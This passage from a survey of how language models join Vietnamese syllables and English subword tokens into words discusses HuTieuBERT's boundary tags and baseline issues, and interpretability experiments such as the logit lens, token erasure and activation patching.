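One example sentence can't show how often ViWordFormer's links match words, but a comparison with a segmented Vietnamese corpus would. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for their English model, checking its trees against hand-drawn ones for 2,416 sentences. The median F1 score over several runs was 49.5%, against 39.8% for trees that always branch to the right.

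Even accurate links would not prove that the model uses "tâm thần" as a unit, because an attention weight doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on that link. Researchers could test this by setting the link between "tâm" and "thần" to zero and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Word tags in HuTieuBERT

HuTieuBERT starts from PhoBERT's trained weights. PhoBERT normally receives a frequent word such as "sinh_viên" (student) as one token, but HuTieuBERT receives "sinh" and "viên" separately, each with a tag from the segmenter VnCoreNLP. B marks the first syllable of a word, M a middle syllable, E the last syllable and S a word of one syllable. The tags for "Tôi là sinh viên" (I am a student) are S, S, B and E.

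HuTieuBERT uses the tags in two ways. One is to mix them into the tokens' starting vectors. Each tag has a learned vector b, and a gate g determines how much of it to combine with the token's vector t:

g = σ(G[b; t] + c)

e = g ⊙ b + (1 − g) ⊙ t

Here [b; t] is the two vectors placed end to end, and the model learns the matrix G and the vector c. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. If one component is 0.8 in the token vector and −0.2 in the tag vector, and the gate is 0.25, the result is 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.55. The model then rescales the mixed vector and passes it to the first layer.

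The tags also change attention in the second and third of the twelve layers. Before the attention scores become weights, the model adds 0.5 to the score for two tokens of the same compound and subtracts 0.3 if they belong to different compounds. Suppose that in "sinh viên đại học" (university student), which consists of the compounds "sinh viên" and "đại học", "viên" would otherwise give each of the four syllables a weight of 0.25. Adding 0.5 multiplies a weight by e^0.5 = 1.65 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, and subtracting 0.3 multiplies it by e^−0.3 = 0.74. "Sinh" and "viên" end up with 0.345 each, and "đại" and "học" with 0.155 each. This is a milder adjustment than ViWordFormer can make, since ViWordFormer can reduce a connection almost to zero.

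A segmenter tags syllables, so HuTieuBERT needs a rule for syllables that the tokeniser breaks up. Only the first fragment of a word keeps the B and only the last keeps the E. All the tokens in between get M. "Lập trình viên" (programmer) shows the effect:

| Token | L | ập | trình | vi | ên |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable it comes from | Lập | Lập | trình | viên | viên |
| Tag of that syllable | B | B | M | E | E |
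| Tag of the token | B | M | M | M | E |

Dinh, Vo and colleagues describe this as preserving morphemic structure, but the tags mark only where the word begins and ends. "Ập", "trình" and "vi" are all tagged M, although only "trình" is a whole morpheme. The tags don't show that "vi" and "ên" together make "viên". The fragments of a one-syllable word are all tagged S, so "py" and "thon", from "Python" in another of their examples, look like two separate words.

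The paper generally calls these tags morpheme boundaries, though an appendix correctly describes them as word boundaries. "Học sinh" has two morphemes and "xà phòng" (soap) has one, but both get the tags B and E. HuTieuBERT's results can therefore show whether information about words helps, but not whether information about morphemes does.

### Comparing HuTieuBERT with PhoBERT

HuTieuBERT scored higher than PhoBERT on nine of the ten tests that Dinh, Vo and colleagues ran. The last column of the table gives other studies' scores for the same size of PhoBERT: Nguyen and Nguyen for the VLSP tests, Truong and colleagues for PhoNER, and Nguyen and colleagues, who built BamiBERT, for student feedback. Part-of-speech tagging is scored by accuracy and the other tests by F1, all in per cent.

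| Test | HuTieuBERT | PhoBERT, same study | PhoBERT, other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, UD_VTB | 95.67 | 91.88 | – |
| Parts of speech, VnDT | 98.73 | 94.65 | – |
| Parts of speech, VLSP 2013 | 96.54 | 96.01 | 96.7 |
| Names, PhoNER | 88.55 | 83.83 | 94.2 |
| Names, VietMed | 58.91 | 56.04 | – |
| Names, VLSP 2016 | 92.35 | 92.27 | 93.6 |
| Student feedback, sentiment | 83.17 | 80.95 | 83.27 |
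| Student feedback, topic | 80.42 | 78.78 | 79.80 |
| Constructive comments | 81.41 | 82.11 | – |
| Toxic comments | 74.15 | 72.53 | – |

The gains of about four points on UD_VTB and VnDT are large compared with the variation over five runs. But on VLSP 2016 the difference is only 0.08 points, and on constructive comments HuTieuBERT did slightly worse. On VietMed, a medical dataset, it also scored lower than the multilingual encoders XLM-R (61.76%) and mBERT (59.81%). Dinh, Vo and colleagues attribute this to English medical terms, which PhoBERT's Vietnamese vocabulary breaks into many pieces.

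On four of the five tests for which another study reports a score for ordinary PhoBERT, that score is higher than HuTieuBERT's. The studies may have divided the data, trained the models or averaged the scores differently, but the gap on PhoNER is too large to dismiss. PhoBERT scored 83.83% in the HuTieuBERT study and 92.0% in Truong and colleagues' study, even though the latter used a macro average, which is a stricter measure here. This suggests that the PhoBERT baseline in the HuTieuBERT study was weakly trained, and much of the apparent gain may come from that.

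Word boundaries are also unlikely to correct many of a well-trained model's errors on PhoNER. Truong and colleagues examined 353 errors by the large version of PhoBERT. The model had found part of a name but misplaced its start or end in only 73 of them. These mistakes usually involved long names of organisations, such as a hospital whose name includes a province, where it is hard to decide which words belong to the name.

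Before fine-tuning HuTieuBERT, Dinh, Vo and colleagues also trained it for five passes on 2 GB of Vietnamese books, a tenth as much text as PhoBERT was originally trained on. They write that all the models went through two stages of training. But they describe the book stage as starting from PhoBERT, which could not apply to XLM-R or mBERT, and say it was meant to take HuTieuBERT beyond the original encoder. It is unclear whether their PhoBERT baseline was also trained on the books. If it was not, the books may account for part of the gain.

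The quality of the boundaries matters too. UD_VTB, a collection of news text (Universal Dependencies, *UD Vietnamese VTB*), comes already divided into words. Universal Dependencies' *Word segmentation in UD v2* explains that words in the Vietnamese treebank may contain spaces because splitting them at every space would make the language look artificially different from others. VnDT and the two VLSP datasets also have hand-marked words, and Dinh, Vo and colleagues did not segment such data again. HuTieuBERT therefore had hand-marked word boundaries in all three part-of-speech tests. On new text it would have to rely on a segmenter, which would make some mistakes.

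### The Chinese version

Dinh, Vo and colleagues applied the same method to ChineseBERT-wwm, a Chinese encoder trained by hiding whole words instead of single characters, and called the result MAChineseBERT. The Jieba segmenter finds the words, and each character gets a tag for its position in the word. In 天安门国庆庆典 (National Day celebrations at Tiananmen), the character 庆 occurs twice in a row. The first ends the word 国庆 (National Day) and gets the tag E, while the second begins 庆典 (celebration) and gets B. The two have the same token vector, but their tags distinguish them before the first layer.

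F1 for finding names rose from 74.40% to 75.71%. Accuracy in identifying parts of speech fell from 82.49% to 81.58%, but macro F1 on that task rose from 78.16% to 83.16%. The model therefore probably improved on rare categories, which count for more in macro F1, and made more mistakes on common ones. Accuracy was the main measure, and Dinh, Vo and colleagues added macro F1 to understand the result. MAChineseBERT also had extra training on Chinese news, so the tags may not have caused these changes.

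### Evidence about early layers

Dinh, Vo and colleagues expected word boundaries to be most useful in early layers, partly because of probing studies of English BERT. They tested this by moving the attention bias to later layers. They also trained one version with only the bias and another with only the tag vectors.

| Test | Bias in layers 2–3 | Bias in layers 6–7 | Bias in layers 10–11 | Bias only, layers 2–3 | Tag vectors only |
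|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD_VTB | 95.67 | 95.38 | 95.07 | 94.61 | 95.30 |
| VnDT | 98.73 | 98.68 | 98.71 | 97.88 | 98.32 |
| VLSP 2013 | 96.54 | 96.33 | 96.42 | 96.17 | 96.34 |
| PhoNER | 88.55 | 88.69 | 88.60 | 88.47 | 88.60 |
| VietMed | 58.91 | 56.91 | 57.38 | 56.80 | 57.15 |
| VLSP 2016 | 92.35 | 91.44 | 91.58 | 91.29 | 91.76 |

(The first three columns are versions with both parts. Layers count from 1.)

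The early bias did best on five of the six tests, but on all three part-of-speech tests its lead over the later positions was 0.6 points or less. These results are weak evidence about where the model needs word boundaries, because all three versions with both parts also mix the tags into the starting vectors, so the boundaries are available from layer 1 even when the bias comes in layer 10.

Using either the tags or the bias alone keeps most of the gain over PhoBERT on UD_VTB. On PhoNER, all five versions score within about 0.2 points of one another and nearly five points above the PhoBERT baseline. One may be enough because both carry the same information. But the gain could also come from something all five versions share, such as the extra training on books. A version with neither the tags nor the bias would distinguish between these explanations, but Dinh, Vo and colleagues did not report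 one.

The bias hardly changes the model's attention. Over 10,000 sentences, the cosine similarity between attention patterns with and without it was about 0.9995, where 1 means identical proportions. In tests of much stronger settings, adding 5 within compounds lowered the similarity to 0.88, while subtracting 5 between compounds left it at 0.99, even though this should almost eliminate attention from one compound to another. (The paper's text describes this difference the other way round.) The second and third layers may therefore give little weight to other compounds even without the bias. That would fit a model that already groups syllables early, but the weight could also be going to one-syllable words or to the markers at the start and end of the sentence.

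ViWordFormer's first two layers also group syllables in pairs, but its formulas would favour short spans in those layers anyway. In the English Tree Transformer, the links in the lowest layers were a poor guide to phrase structure, and Wang and colleagues got their best trees by ignoring them. The Vietnamese links in those layers might still be reliable, because compounds are smaller than phrases.

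Both models are compatible with the idea that Vietnamese words form in early layers, as words do in several large models trained mostly on English. But ViWordFormer is built to favour pairs, and HuTieuBERT starts with the word boundaries. An ordinary model such as BamiBERT has neither feature, and might join "học" and "sinh" at a different depth or not at all. Finding out would require measuring its hidden states layer by layer.

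## How language models join several tokens into one word

Most of the evidence on how ordinary models handle a word's tokens comes from English. Several groups have found that early layers combine the tokens of an English word into one representation, which researchers call detokenisation. In a generative model this usually happens at the word's last token, the first position with access to all the word's tokens.

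English suits these experiments because it puts spaces between words and because thousands of its words also exist as single tokens. A researcher can therefore compare what a model builds from the pieces of a word with what it produces for the whole word. The Vietnamese word "học sinh" (student) normally has no single-token form to use in such a comparison.

### Reading a word from its last token

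Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether a model distinguishes words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokeniser splits into two to four tokens. To make non-words, they shuffled the tokens between words but kept each in a position where it normally occurs, so "ing" stayed at the end. They then took Llama 2 7B's hidden state at the last token of each word or non-word and classified it by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples.

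Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. It reached only 61% with the second-to-last token of longer words. Those tokens also follow tokens they often appear with, so the 89% probably reflects the completed word and not just a common sequence. The test would be harder to run in Vietnamese, because most syllables are words by themselves and a shuffled pair could easily be a possible phrase.

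To find out which word a hidden state represents, Kaplan and colleagues used the logit lens. This method compares a hidden state h with a vector for every token in the vocabulary and picks the closest match. Researchers normally use the vectors with which the model chooses its next token. Kaplan and colleagues wanted the current word, so they used the table of starting vectors, E:

closest token = the w for which h·E(w) is largest

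They split single-token words into several tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the hidden state at "ts" was closest to the vector for "cats". In Llama 2 7B, the last token's hidden state was closest to the whole word's vector for more than 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. For misspelt words, the figure for at least one layer was 66%. This criterion may be too strict, because the nearest vectors in tables of token vectors often belong to spelling variants. Shravan (2026, *Kronecker Embeddings*) found this in six recent models, where the neighbours of "run" were forms such as "Run" rather than "running" or "runner".

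The logit lens can't identify a word that has no token of its own. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that interprets a hidden state by having the model generate text from it. They ran the model on a text containing the word and copied the hidden state at the word's last token. They then ran the model on the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replacing the starting vector for X with the copied one. If the model wrote out the whole word, that single vector contained enough information to identify it.

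Vectors from layers 5 to 7 produced the right word in up to 64% of cases, and the model produced 77.4% of the words correctly from at least one layer. Its training did not include such vectors as input, so these successes are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy would be.

Patchscopes can also produce a word for the wrong reason. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites work showing that familiar word associations can override the information in the copied vector. Some Vietnamese words would be especially prone to this. "Đẽ" occurs only after "đẹp", so a model might write "đẹp đẽ" (beautiful) even if the vector represented only "đẽ". A Vietnamese experiment would therefore need to repeat the test using a vector from a run in which the last syllable stood alone.

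Kaplan and colleagues also turned the recovered vectors into new vocabulary entries. In Arabic, after brief training of two matrices that adjusted these entries, Llama 2 predicted the new tokens correctly 40.2% of the time, compared with 11.7% when the entries started as the average of each word's old token vectors. Starting from averages had also failed for LFM2.5's new Vietnamese tokens.

### What the last token loses

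When a hidden state comes to represent a whole word, it may stop representing the separate tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify nearby tokens from a hidden state, including the token at that position and those just before it. In the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of names such as "Star Wars". From the hidden state at "Wars", the probes could no longer reliably identify "Wars" or the "Star" before it. The same drop occurred at the last token of English words split into several tokens, but not at other tokens.

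A language model can treat "Star Wars" as a unit, even though the tokeniser can't merge tokens across the space. The space in "học sinh" therefore doesn't prevent a model from treating its tokens as a unit either.

Feucht and colleagues turned erasure into a score for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here t runs over the positions in the sequence and i is −1 or −2. δ(t, i) is the probability that a layer 1 probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i, minus the same probability for layer 9. It is large when the token becomes harder to read from layer 1 to layer 9. s is +1 if that token belongs to the sequence and −1 if the token comes before the sequence.

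Suppose that at "sinh" in "học sinh" the probability of "học" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and that of "sinh" from 1.0 to 0.4, while the probabilities of tokens before the word stay the same. The score is then (0.6 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.26. If information about the tokens before "học" also disappeared, the score would be lower, because the unit might then be longer than "học sinh".

Feucht and colleagues used the score to divide texts into the highest-scoring sequences. In a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, Llama 2's top sequences included "dramatic", "twists" and "low bass". They recovered about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of these were multi-token words or names. But the list contained fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles.

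Erasure alone cannot account for the highest scores. Losing all trace of both tokens in a two-token sequence would add at most 0.4 to its score. "Storm", as two tokens, scored 0.716, so by the published formula at least 0.316 must have come from tokens before the word becoming easier to read.

Only 5% of the sequences from Llama 3 were multi-token words or names. Many of the others were phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, so more English words are single tokens and the sequences left to join are longer. A Vietnamese model that receives whole syllables might join them into both compounds and set phrases. A list of these sequences would resemble Giáp's class of phrasal lexemes and would not show whether the compounds are words.

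Erasure could be used to test whether a model joins the syllables of "xà phòng" (soap). If it does, a probe should no longer be able to identify the token "phòng" from the hidden state. However, this result would not show whether the hidden state keeps the everyday meaning of "phòng", which is "room".

### Patching one word into another

The 2024 experiments located detokenisation in the early and middle layers but did not establish which parts of a layer cause it. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, investigated this with English words that exist as single tokens. They ran Llama 2 7B on each word twice, once as one token and once split into two, and compared the results near the end of the model. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two hidden states at layer 30 of 32:

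canonicity = (h_split · h_whole) / (|h_split| |h_whole|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Canonicity also predicted the model's behaviour. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

The better split did not always follow morphemes. "Shown" had a canonicity of 0.96 when split into "sh" and "own", but 0.29 when split into "show" and "n". After "show" and "n", the model's top prediction was "ights", as if the "n" had started the word "nights". Similarly, "ad" and "vanced" gave nearly the same predictions as the whole word "advanced", but after "advance" and "d" the model predicted "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". Busigin and Pinter picked several of their examples for the large gap between splits,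 and a single letter may be an unusually poor last token. Still, splitting at a morpheme boundary was not enough for the model to recover the word, which fits the weak link between morpheme alignment and performance in other studies.

To separate the effects of attention and the MLP, Busigin and Pinter built thousands of pairs of split words that share one token. In each pair, the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly.

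| Shared token | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (poor) | 0.91 | err + or (error) | 0.48 |
| First | fo + lder (folder) | 0.94 | fo + od (food) | 0.51 |

They then used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another to test what it causes. For "poor" and "error", they ran the model on "po" and "or" and saved the output of one layer's attention at "or". They ran it again on "err" and "or", replaced the corresponding output with the saved one, and let the later layers continue as usual. If the final hidden state now resembled the one for "poor", the copied vector must have carried information about that word. They measured the effect as

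gap closed = (c_patched − c_failed) / (c_successful − c_failed)

where each c is the average similarity to the word in the successful split.

Patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter count from zero) raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for an unpatched successful split. This closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component at any layer. Copying the vector from an unrelated word closed only 8%. The original patch also increased how often the most likely next token matched the one for the whole word, from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases.

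The result was different for pairs that share their first token, such as "folder" and "food". Patching the layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Attention brings nearly the same information about "fo" to the second token in both words, so copying it from one to the other changes little. The MLP then combines this information with "lder" or "od", producing different representations for the two words.

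Three attention heads together accounted for 39% of the gap in pairs like "poor" and "error". Their output at the second token only slightly resembles the vector for the whole word (average cosine similarity 0.053). Attention therefore adds a small signal that depends on the first token, rather than a finished representation of "poor", and the MLP uses this signal.

Models need more layers to join words that are split into more tokens. Patching the full hidden state at the last token closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. In the longer words, the middle tokens pass on information from the first token. A probe on the layer 2 hidden states could already predict which two-token splits would succeed. Given one successful and one failed split, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time for words alone and 97% for words in Wikipedia sentences.

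### Differences between models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment on twelve models, also in English. The table gives the share of the gap closed by patching the last token's full hidden state after layer 1, and the first layer at which this share reaches 80%. All figures are for two-token words in pairs like "poor" and "error".

| Model | How it encodes position | Closed at layer 1 | Layer for 80% |
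|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 82.8% | 1 |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE | 74.0% | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 62.2% | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 60.5% | 2 |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 59.9% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 51.9% | 2 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned | 25.8% | 7 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned | 15.7% | 10 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 4.0% | 5 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 2.3% | 7 |
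| GPT-2 XL | learned | 2.3% | 7 |

RoPE rotates queries and keys so that attention depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi reduces attention in proportion to that distance. Models with learned positions add a separate vector for each position. Busigin and Pinter suggest that these models must first identify the preceding token, which spreads detokenisation over more layers. They have not tested this explanation, but size and training data don't account for the split. GPT-J and GPT-Neo had the same training corpus and tokeniser but are at opposite ends of the table. The newest of the twelve models dates from 2024.

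Even GPT-2, where detokenisation is slow, has weights in its first layer that favour it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed this without running the model on any text. They split the attention score in the first layer into six terms, one of which depends on the two tokens and hardly at all on their positions:

T(i, j) = eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ)

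Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the starting vectors of the current and the earlier token, W combines the head's query and key matrices, and σᵢ and σⱼ adjust for scale. In one head, the highest-scoring earlier token for "tarian" was "Liber", as in "Libertarian". In another, the top five for "Jackson" included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Other terms depend only on position and favour nearby tokens. Together, the two kinds of term direct attention to tokens that are both close to the current one and likely to pair with it.

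W is not symmetric, so "sinh" could have a strong affinity for an earlier "học" even if "học" had little for an earlier "sinh". But affinity in the weights does not show how much the layer contributes to the finished word. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the gap had barely narrowed after two layers.

### Stored words and computed words

Kaplan and colleagues agree with Busigin and Pinter that attention first collects information from the earlier tokens and that the MLP then uses it, but the two groups disagree about how. Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving the word from an inner lexicon stored in its weights, while Busigin and Pinter describe it as computing the word's representation from the word's parts.

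Part of the evidence for a lexicon comes from applying the logit lens to MLP outputs. When Kaplan and colleagues did this with misspelt words, the intended word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. They also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. This reduced the share of words that the logit lens could recover from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had almost no effect.

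Kaplan and colleagues tried a similar intervention on Llama 2, which named a country's capital correctly 88% of the time when the country's name was split in two. Accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the outputs matching the name, and to 74% when they removed random ones.

To test whether the layer 1 MLP looks up a stored word, Busigin and Pinter multiplied its output at the second token by a factor α. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at the normal setting of α = 1, then declined at higher values. They argue that looking up a stored word would have produced a sudden step, so the smooth change rules out discrete retrieval.

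This inference is weaker than it looks because scaling the MLP's output would change the vector's direction smoothly even if retrieval were all or nothing. If the MLP retrieved a complete stored vector m for "poor" and added it to the existing vector x, scaling the output by α would give x + αm, whose direction varies smoothly with α. A better test would gradually weaken the MLP's input and check whether its output changes suddenly.

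The two accounts are also closer than their names suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because a word may combine several stored vectors and may be stored in more than one layer. The different depths are compatible too. By layer 2, the hidden state contains enough information for later layers to complete the word, but it may take several more layers to resemble a vector that the logit lens or Patchscopes can identify.

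Vietnamese reduplication, which produces forms such as "học hiếc" (studying and stuff), could help show whether models retrieve words from a stored lexicon or compute them from their parts. A lexicon with one entry per word would have no entry for a new form of this kind, while a general computation could still represent it. Computation would be favoured if models handled rare "-iếc" forms as early and as well as common compounds, and retrieval would be more plausible if they handled only the common compounds this way.

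### Addition and the order of syllables

The simplest way to compute a word would be to add the vectors of its parts. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested this on 3,432 English words, such as "limit", that can also be split into two tokens ("li" and "mit"). They ran the two pieces through the model separately and combined their hidden states by addition, multiplication or absolute difference. They then looked for the rotation W that best maps the combined vectors X onto the whole-word vectors Y:

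W* = the rotation W for which ‖WX − Y‖ is smallest

(W may also include a reflection.) An unseen word counted as a success if its rotated vector was closest to the correct whole word.

Addition worked best in all six models, but it worked better in some than in others. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums matched the whole words well in all layers. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, the match weakened in later layers, and in Llama 3 and 3.1 it was only moderate at the start and disappeared almost at once. Words of several morphemes, including compounds such as "hotpot", fitted addition better than words of one morpheme such as "limit". Addition might therefore fit "học sinh" better than "xà phòng", but the experiment covered only English.

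Simple addition can't distinguish "học sinh" (student) from "sinh học" (biology), because

v(học) + v(sinh) = v(sinh) + v(học)

and a rotation maps identical vectors to identical results. Gong and colleagues make the same point with "black hole" and "hole black". The English experiment hardly tests for this problem, since reversing "li" and "mit" does not produce another word. Addition could therefore score well even though it discards the order.

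A model can still use something like addition if it treats the two positions differently. Suppose "học" is (1, 0) and "sinh" is (0, 1), and attention adds half of the earlier vector to the later one. At the last position, "học sinh" becomes (0.5, 1) and "sinh học" becomes (1, 0.5). A real attention head multiplies the earlier vector by a learned matrix instead of halving it, so the two results can differ much more. This fits what Busigin and Pinter found, since the first token reaches the last position only through attention, while the last token is already there.

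Peng and colleagues also ran the two pieces through the model together before adding their hidden states, so that the first could influence the second. The match improved in all six models and became strong in the middle layers of the Llama models. The Llama models therefore seem to need both pieces in context before anything like addition works. The sums now depended on the order of the pieces, because a piece's hidden state changes with what comes before it.

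To obtain a vector for a multi-token expression, Gong and colleagues put the expression in a fixed prompt, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". They then took the hidden states from that sentence, subtracted what is common to all such prompts, and combined the results. To test this method, they split 500 English words such as "airport" into two tokens and tried to match each resulting vector to the right word among the 500. Across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the method matched 98.0% to 99.8% of words correctly, compared with 23.4% to 66.8% for averaging the vectors of the two pieces.

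This shows that models can recover a word from its pieces, but not at which layer. The method also works for expressions that contain a space. When Llama 3.1 8B read a description of the boundary around an object that traps light, the hidden state at layer 24 matched "black hole" better than any other candidate or single token. A researcher could use the method to get separate vectors for "học sinh" and "sinh học" and see which one a hidden state resembles.

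### Tests outside English

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, ran a version of Kaplan and colleagues' Patchscopes test in fourteen languages, including Vietnamese, with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B as their main model. They wanted to add words to its vocabulary for languages that its tokeniser breaks into many pieces, and used the test to find which words the model could already reassemble. A word passed if the hidden state at any of its tokens, in any layer, led the model to write it out.

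In the low-resource languages, which included Amharic, Burmese and Māori, at least a third of the candidate words failed. Some failures may come from the test rather than from how the model handles the words. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 4B did worse than its size would predict, so they examined its output for a sample of words in Gujarati and Odia. The 4B model often wrote free text or began reasoning about the task. About 65% of its outputs followed the repetition format, compared with nearly 90% for the 2B model.

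The experiment did not test Vietnamese compounds such as "học sinh", because each candidate was a string between spaces. Vietnamese candidates could only be syllables that the tokeniser splits, or foreign words or names. Only 1,256 such strings occurred often enough in 10,000 Vietnamese text sequences, compared with 2,904 in Hungarian and 9,895 in Amharic. This agrees with the earlier evidence that Qwen3 has whole tokens for most common Vietnamese syllables. Success in Vietnamese would show that the model joins fragments into syllables, but not that it joins syllables into words.

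Mehta and colleagues also found that models often assemble a word in stages. The tokeniser splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The hidden state at "ay" represented "Lay" after the first layer, and the one at "la" represented the full name by the fifth. They call this subword detokenisation, and their method, FragMend, adds the intermediate pieces to the vocabulary along with whole words. A model might assemble "lập trình viên" (programmer), which one tokeniser cuts into five pieces, in a similar way. It might first join "vi" and "ên" into the syllable "viên" and only later connect that with the two syllables before it.

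There is less evidence from Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used the logit lens to examine how early layers assemble words before and after further training on a language. The training improved assembly in Arabic and German but increased fragmentation in Chinese. The paper suggests the model relies more on memorisation for Chinese but does not test this directly.

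*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that early attention between the parts of a word also matters when models receive text character by character. None of these studies examines how separate Vietnamese or Thai syllables form a word, and no one appears to have published a replication of the English patching experiments in Vietnamese, Thai or Chinese.

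### What would count as joining "học" and "sinh"

A comparison in Busigin and Pinter's experiment shows why the English results can't simply be applied to Vietnamese. Attention in layer 1 also moves information between ordinary neighbouring words, so they repeated the patching with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed only 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The difference is large, though part of it may come from selection, because they had chosen the split words for large differences in success and could not do the same for the ordinary pairs.

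Like "po" and "or", the tokens of "học sinh" form one dictionary word, but like "the" and "cat", they are separated by a space and can each be a word. The second token of a split English word has no leading space, which marks it as a continuation. The token for "sinh" in "học sinh" does have a leading space, just as it does when "sinh" begins a new word.

Possible words can also overlap in Vietnamese in a way that English spelling prevents. In "học sinh học sinh học" (students study biology), every syllable after the first forms a familiar compound with the one before it. A layer that joined each syllable to the previous one would produce "student", "biology", "student" and "biology" at the last four positions, and only the first and last would be correct. Busigin and Pinter found that the last token of a word contains little of the wider context at layer 2, so a model that joined syllables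 this early would probably have to correct some of the resulting words later.

Canonicity requires a single-token version of each word, which most Vietnamese tokenisers don't have for "học sinh". In their comparison with ordinary word pairs, Busigin and Pinter instead measured how closely the patched run's hidden state at layer 30 came to resemble the other run's. This measure doesn't require single-token versions, so it would also work for pairs of Vietnamese compounds with the same last syllable, such as "học sinh" and "vệ sinh" (hygiene). For comparison, researchers could use phrases in which "sinh" is a separate verb, such as "mẹ sinh" (mother gives birth) and "chị sinh" (older sister gives birth).

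A much larger effect for the compounds would suggest that the model joins their syllables. The test would also need frequent pairs that are not words, such as "là một" (is a). If these behaved like "học sinh", the model would be joining syllables that often occur together, whether or not they form a word.

Another way to address the missing token is to use PhoBERT, whose vocabulary includes frequent compounds as single tokens. A researcher could give it such a compound first as one token and then as two syllables, and compare the hidden states as Busigin and Pinter did. PhoBERT is an encoder, so the joined representation might appear at either syllable. It was also trained on segmented text, so the result might not apply to a model such as BamiBERT.

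## What models do when their usual tokens are taken away

Most of the English detokenisation experiments compared the units a model builds against single tokens from its own vocabulary, so the units they found could come from the tokeniser or from the language. To separate these explanations, researchers have given models single letters, retrained a large model to read bytes, and built models that determine their own units.

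### Rebuilding tokens from letters

A tokeniser's vocabulary normally includes single letters, so a researcher can skip the merges and give a model "c", "a" and "t" instead of "cat". In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Zhipeng Yang and colleagues did this with English multiple-choice questions and models that had no extra training for the task. They wanted to know whether the models' layers work directly with letters or first rebuild the missing tokens.

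After each layer, they compared the hidden state at every letter with the model's table of starting vectors, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done for split words, and listed the five closest tokens. Let T be the set of tokens that the tokeniser would normally have produced for the text, and P the set of all tokens on the lists. The recovery score for the layer is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

For a Vietnamese model with one token per syllable, T would contain three tokens for "học sinh đọc" (students read). If "học" and "đọc" appeared on the lists after layer 5 but "sinh" did not, the score for that layer would be 2/3.

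The table gives results for two of the four tests, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The last column gives the highest score in any layer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, usual tokens | Accuracy, letters | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | ARC-Easy | 96.8 | 93.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CommonsenseQA | 80.7 | 74.8 | 96.4 |
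| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 95.6 | 93.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CommonsenseQA | 85.3 | 76.2 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 52.8 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CommonsenseQA | 73.9 | 40.5 | 55.9 |

Scores across the four tests ranged from 51.1 to 96.8, so some layer always held at least half of the missing tokens in recognisable form. Gemma recovered most of them in its early layers. Llama recovered about a quarter early on and most of the rest in its middle and late layers. The measure overstates recovery a little because it counts a token wherever it appears in the text. Counting only matches at the token's own letters lowered the scores slightly but left the pattern across layers unchanged.

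Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. Within a model family, models with stronger recovery in early layers lost less accuracy, but they were also larger.

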